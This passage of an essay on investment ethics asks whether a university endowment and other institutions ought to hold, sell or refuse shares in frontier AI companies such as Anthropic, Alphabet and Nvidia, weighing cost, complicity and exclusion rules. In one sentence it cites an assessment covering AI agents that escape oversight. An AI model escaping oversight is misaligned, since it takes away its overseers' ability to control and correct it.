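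The loss of diversification would be slight. If Alphabet's return typically differs from the rest of the index by 30 points a year, a fund without Alphabet will typically differ from the index by 3.28% of that, or 0.98 points. MSCI puts the index's volatility over the past five years, measured by the standard deviation of its returns, at 14.94% a year. If Alphabet's gains and losses relative to other shares have nothing to do with how the market moves, the new volatility is

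√(14.94² + 0.98²) = 14.97%

So the university would take on hardly any extra risk. Its trustees would notice the change mostly when someone compared the university's results with a rival's.

Nvidia doesn't build the models that people fear most, so the trustees are a step further from any wrong. But it helps the companies that build them far more than a shareholder could. It designs chips for this work, and it bought shares in Anthropic's private sale. Norway's ethics council judged companies supplying a state at war by tests such as how foreseeable the abuse was and whether the company had adapted its products. Those tests would count against Nvidia more than against a power company that serves the same data centres. In Nvidia's favour, the same chips also run weather forecasts and drug research. Selling the $10 million would bring the endowment closer to the index, which already provides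 $26.3 million of Nvidia. But the university couldn't then announce that it had left the company, because nearly three-quarters of its stake would remain.

For a foundation that exists to stop frontier development, integrity would make the case against the Anthropic shares much stronger.

### What each reason asks for

Declining new issues suits trustees who object to supplying AI companies with money. They would turn down public offerings, private rounds and new bonds, but could keep their index funds. The policy is cheap and easy to explain. It leaves existing shareholdings in place, so a trustee who worries that directors run a dangerous company partly for her needs a different policy.

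Institutional investors can exclude named companies, or they can keep the shares, vote for better safety and object in public, as a dissenting judge does. The usual reason to vote is the chance of success, which is poor at these companies. Anthropic's founders can outlast any revolt by ordinary shareholders, and Alphabet's two founders hold a majority of its votes. When an investor holds shares through an index fund, the fund's manager normally casts the votes. An investor such as a university would therefore be keeping the shares to dissent rather than to win. It would have to dissent loudly enough to be heard, so staying silent for years in the hope of influence wouldn't count.

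Giving away the gains addresses only the concern about profiting. The university could put the $2.3 million it had made on Anthropic by 3 December into AI safety research, which would at least benefit some of the people at risk. A pension fund can't adopt this policy because its gains belong to its members.

The last option is to sell, or decline to buy, and say what would bring the investor back. Stating conditions makes it clear that the refusal is not a view about the price. The conditions should be things that a company can do and an outsider can check, such as letting independent evaluators publish their findings before each major release. Trustees persuaded by the argument from consent will find conditions harder to write, because no evaluator hired by the company can consent on the public's behalf. These trustees would have to wait for public rules on what developers may risk.

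These reasons often conflict. Investors who want to express disapproval need publicity, and refusing to buy a famous company in the week it lists will attract more of it than a careful policy on 40 obscure ones. Investors concerned with integrity have reason to favour the policy, because they need to be consistent. Those who worry about taint would rather sell quietly and have nothing more to do with the company, which makes it hard to express disapproval. Engagement also looks dangerous to them, because trustees who meet executives every quarter will hear the company's excuses in their most persuasive form.

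Setting conditions for reinvestment creates a similar conflict. Conditions make sense if the trustees want to express disapproval or put pressure on the company. But if they are refusing to invest because ownership would gradually weaken their judgement, a safer product doesn't remove that risk, and a promise to buy back in gives them a reason to conclude that the company has improved.

A mixed policy suits the university better than applying one option to everything. It should decline new shares and new bonds from companies whose main business is frontier AI, ask the venture manager for an opt-out, and publish both rules with its reasons. Because it has concluded that these companies wrong the public, it should also sell the Anthropic shares it bought, unless it can say what it will use them for and when. It can keep the index fund as long as it admits what the fund contains. Whether to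 sell the Nvidia shares is harder to decide. I would have no strong objection to a board keeping them, but it should be able to explain why.

### What institutions have done so far

*The AI backlash is hitting sustainable investors* (Ellmen, 2026) reports that the Ford Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation together bought 250,000 Anthropic shares for $7.5 million in 2024. They chose the company because they thought its purpose fitted their missions and set it apart from an industry that cared only about profit. The share price has since risen about 50-fold, so the shares would now be worth some $375 million if the three kept them all. A small investment made to express values can thus become a large financial interest, and the foundations now have a much stronger motive to keep believing in the company than they had when they bought.

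Pension investors have mostly made public requests. New York City's comptroller and SOC Investment Group, for example, called for Anthropic to delay its listing. There seems to be no widely reported case of an institution excluding Anthropic or OpenAI on ethical grounds, but a religious order or a small charity could easily have done so without making the news, and Anthropic had been public for barely two weeks by early December.

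Churches helped pioneer the shareholder resolution during the campaign against apartheid in South Africa, and religious investors, trade unions and ethical fund managers have used it to ask technology companies about AI. These resolutions generally seek disclosure. In February 2024, for example, 37.5% of the votes at Apple's annual meeting backed a request from the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, for a report on how the company used AI and what ethical guidelines it followed. Such a vote can embarrass managers even when the resolution fails. But asking for a report hardly amounts to disowning a company's main business, so it would do little for an owner who thinks that business is wrong.

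Rating agencies have been harsher. Sustainalytics, which scores companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters, rated Anthropic high risk just before it listed, with AI governance as a central concern (Lupu 2026, *Sustainalytics*). In June, MSCI had given SpaceX its lowest ESG grade, the same one it gave Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, according to *SpaceX handed ‘same ESG rating as Russia after Ukraine invasion’* (National Technology News).

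These ratings mainly measure how far such problems threaten a company's finances and how well it manages them. A poor rating may therefore give an American pension trustee a lawful reason for caution, but she can't tell from it whether the company wrongs anybody. Ben Caldecott and Jakob Thomä address a question closer to that one in an assessment of Anthropic for investors. They look for thresholds beyond which AI's contribution to social instability outweighs its benefits, in areas from mass surveillance to AI agents that escape oversight (Caldecott 2026, *What does Anthropic mean for the safe operating space for AI?*). A trustee worried about complicity needs this kind of evidence, although weighing benefits against harms doesn't show whether the people at risk agreed to be exposed.

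Sustainable funds spent two decades buying technology shares as a clean alternative to oil and tobacco, which now puts them in an awkward position. Trustnet quotes Patrick O'Hara of LGPS Central, which manages more than £90 billion for British local government pensions: "There is a bit of a tech problem in sustainable funds." Meanwhile, ESG and environmental funds took in about $485 billion in 2021 but lost $82 billion in 2025, according to Fortune's *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (2026), and big institutions have eased the pressure they once put on companies.

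The public has moved the other way. In polls that Ellmen cites, Americans were evenly split in August 2025 on having a data centre in their community, but a year later 75% were opposed and 15% in favour. This hostility could lead to a convention that decent institutions don't own AI companies. But that convention may be based on concerns about electricity, water and jobs, so a fund that sold because it feared a catastrophe would still have to explain its reasons.

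### Whether refusing one company is arbitrary

A university that refuses to hold Anthropic but keeps Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia is open to the complaint that it still has most of its exposure to frontier AI. If a tenth of Alphabet's value comes from its frontier models, the index fund gives the university $1.6 million of frontier AI through Alphabet alone, about twice its $760,000 of Anthropic.

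Trustees who refuse to buy shares in Anthropic's offering while holding Alphabet through an index fund can't claim to have clean hands. But their refusal isn't arbitrary, because the two investments differ in three ways that matter: how essential the danger is to the business, whether the investor supplies new money, and whether the investor picks the company by name. Anthropic and OpenAI don't differ in these ways, so trustees who rely on them must be ready to refuse both.

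Other differences don't justify singling out Anthropic. It is more famous than most of its rivals and has been franker about the risk of extinction. But if trustees excluded it for what its prospectus admits and kept a competitor that admits less, they would be penalising candour, and the prospectus's warning applies to any company building similar systems. If the trustees believed that Anthropic was the most careful developer, a rule based on essential danger could still exclude it, but they would need to explain this plainly, since outsiders would otherwise take the exclusion to mean that Anthropic was the worst.

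Cost is a more respectable reason for limiting which companies a fund excludes. If Anthropic makes up 0.15% of a fund and beats the other shares by 30 percentage points, leaving it out costs the fund less than 0.05 points. But if Bianco's 41 companies beat the rest of the S&P 500 by only ten points, a fund without them would trail the index by 4.9 points, and it would have given up several power companies to avoid a danger that comes from a few laboratories. A fund that can't afford to exclude them all should still exclude those it can, just as a person who can't keep every promise should still keep the ones she can. Trustees who use this defence should check that they haven't simply excluded the company they would miss least.

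A written rule would make that check easier. The university might exclude any company that gets most of its revenue from developing frontier models, and review larger groups when their AI business passes a stated share. The exclusion would apply to Anthropic and OpenAI but not to Alphabet, Microsoft or, for now, SpaceX. Any threshold will produce odd results near the line, and a revenue test has a particular weakness because a rich conglomerate could run the world's most dangerous laboratory and earn almost nothing from it. The trustees could address that by adding a test of conduct, as Norway did alongside its list of forbidden products. They should settle the wording before OpenAI lists, which GlobalCapital expected in 2027, so that nobody can say they wrote the rule to fit the company.
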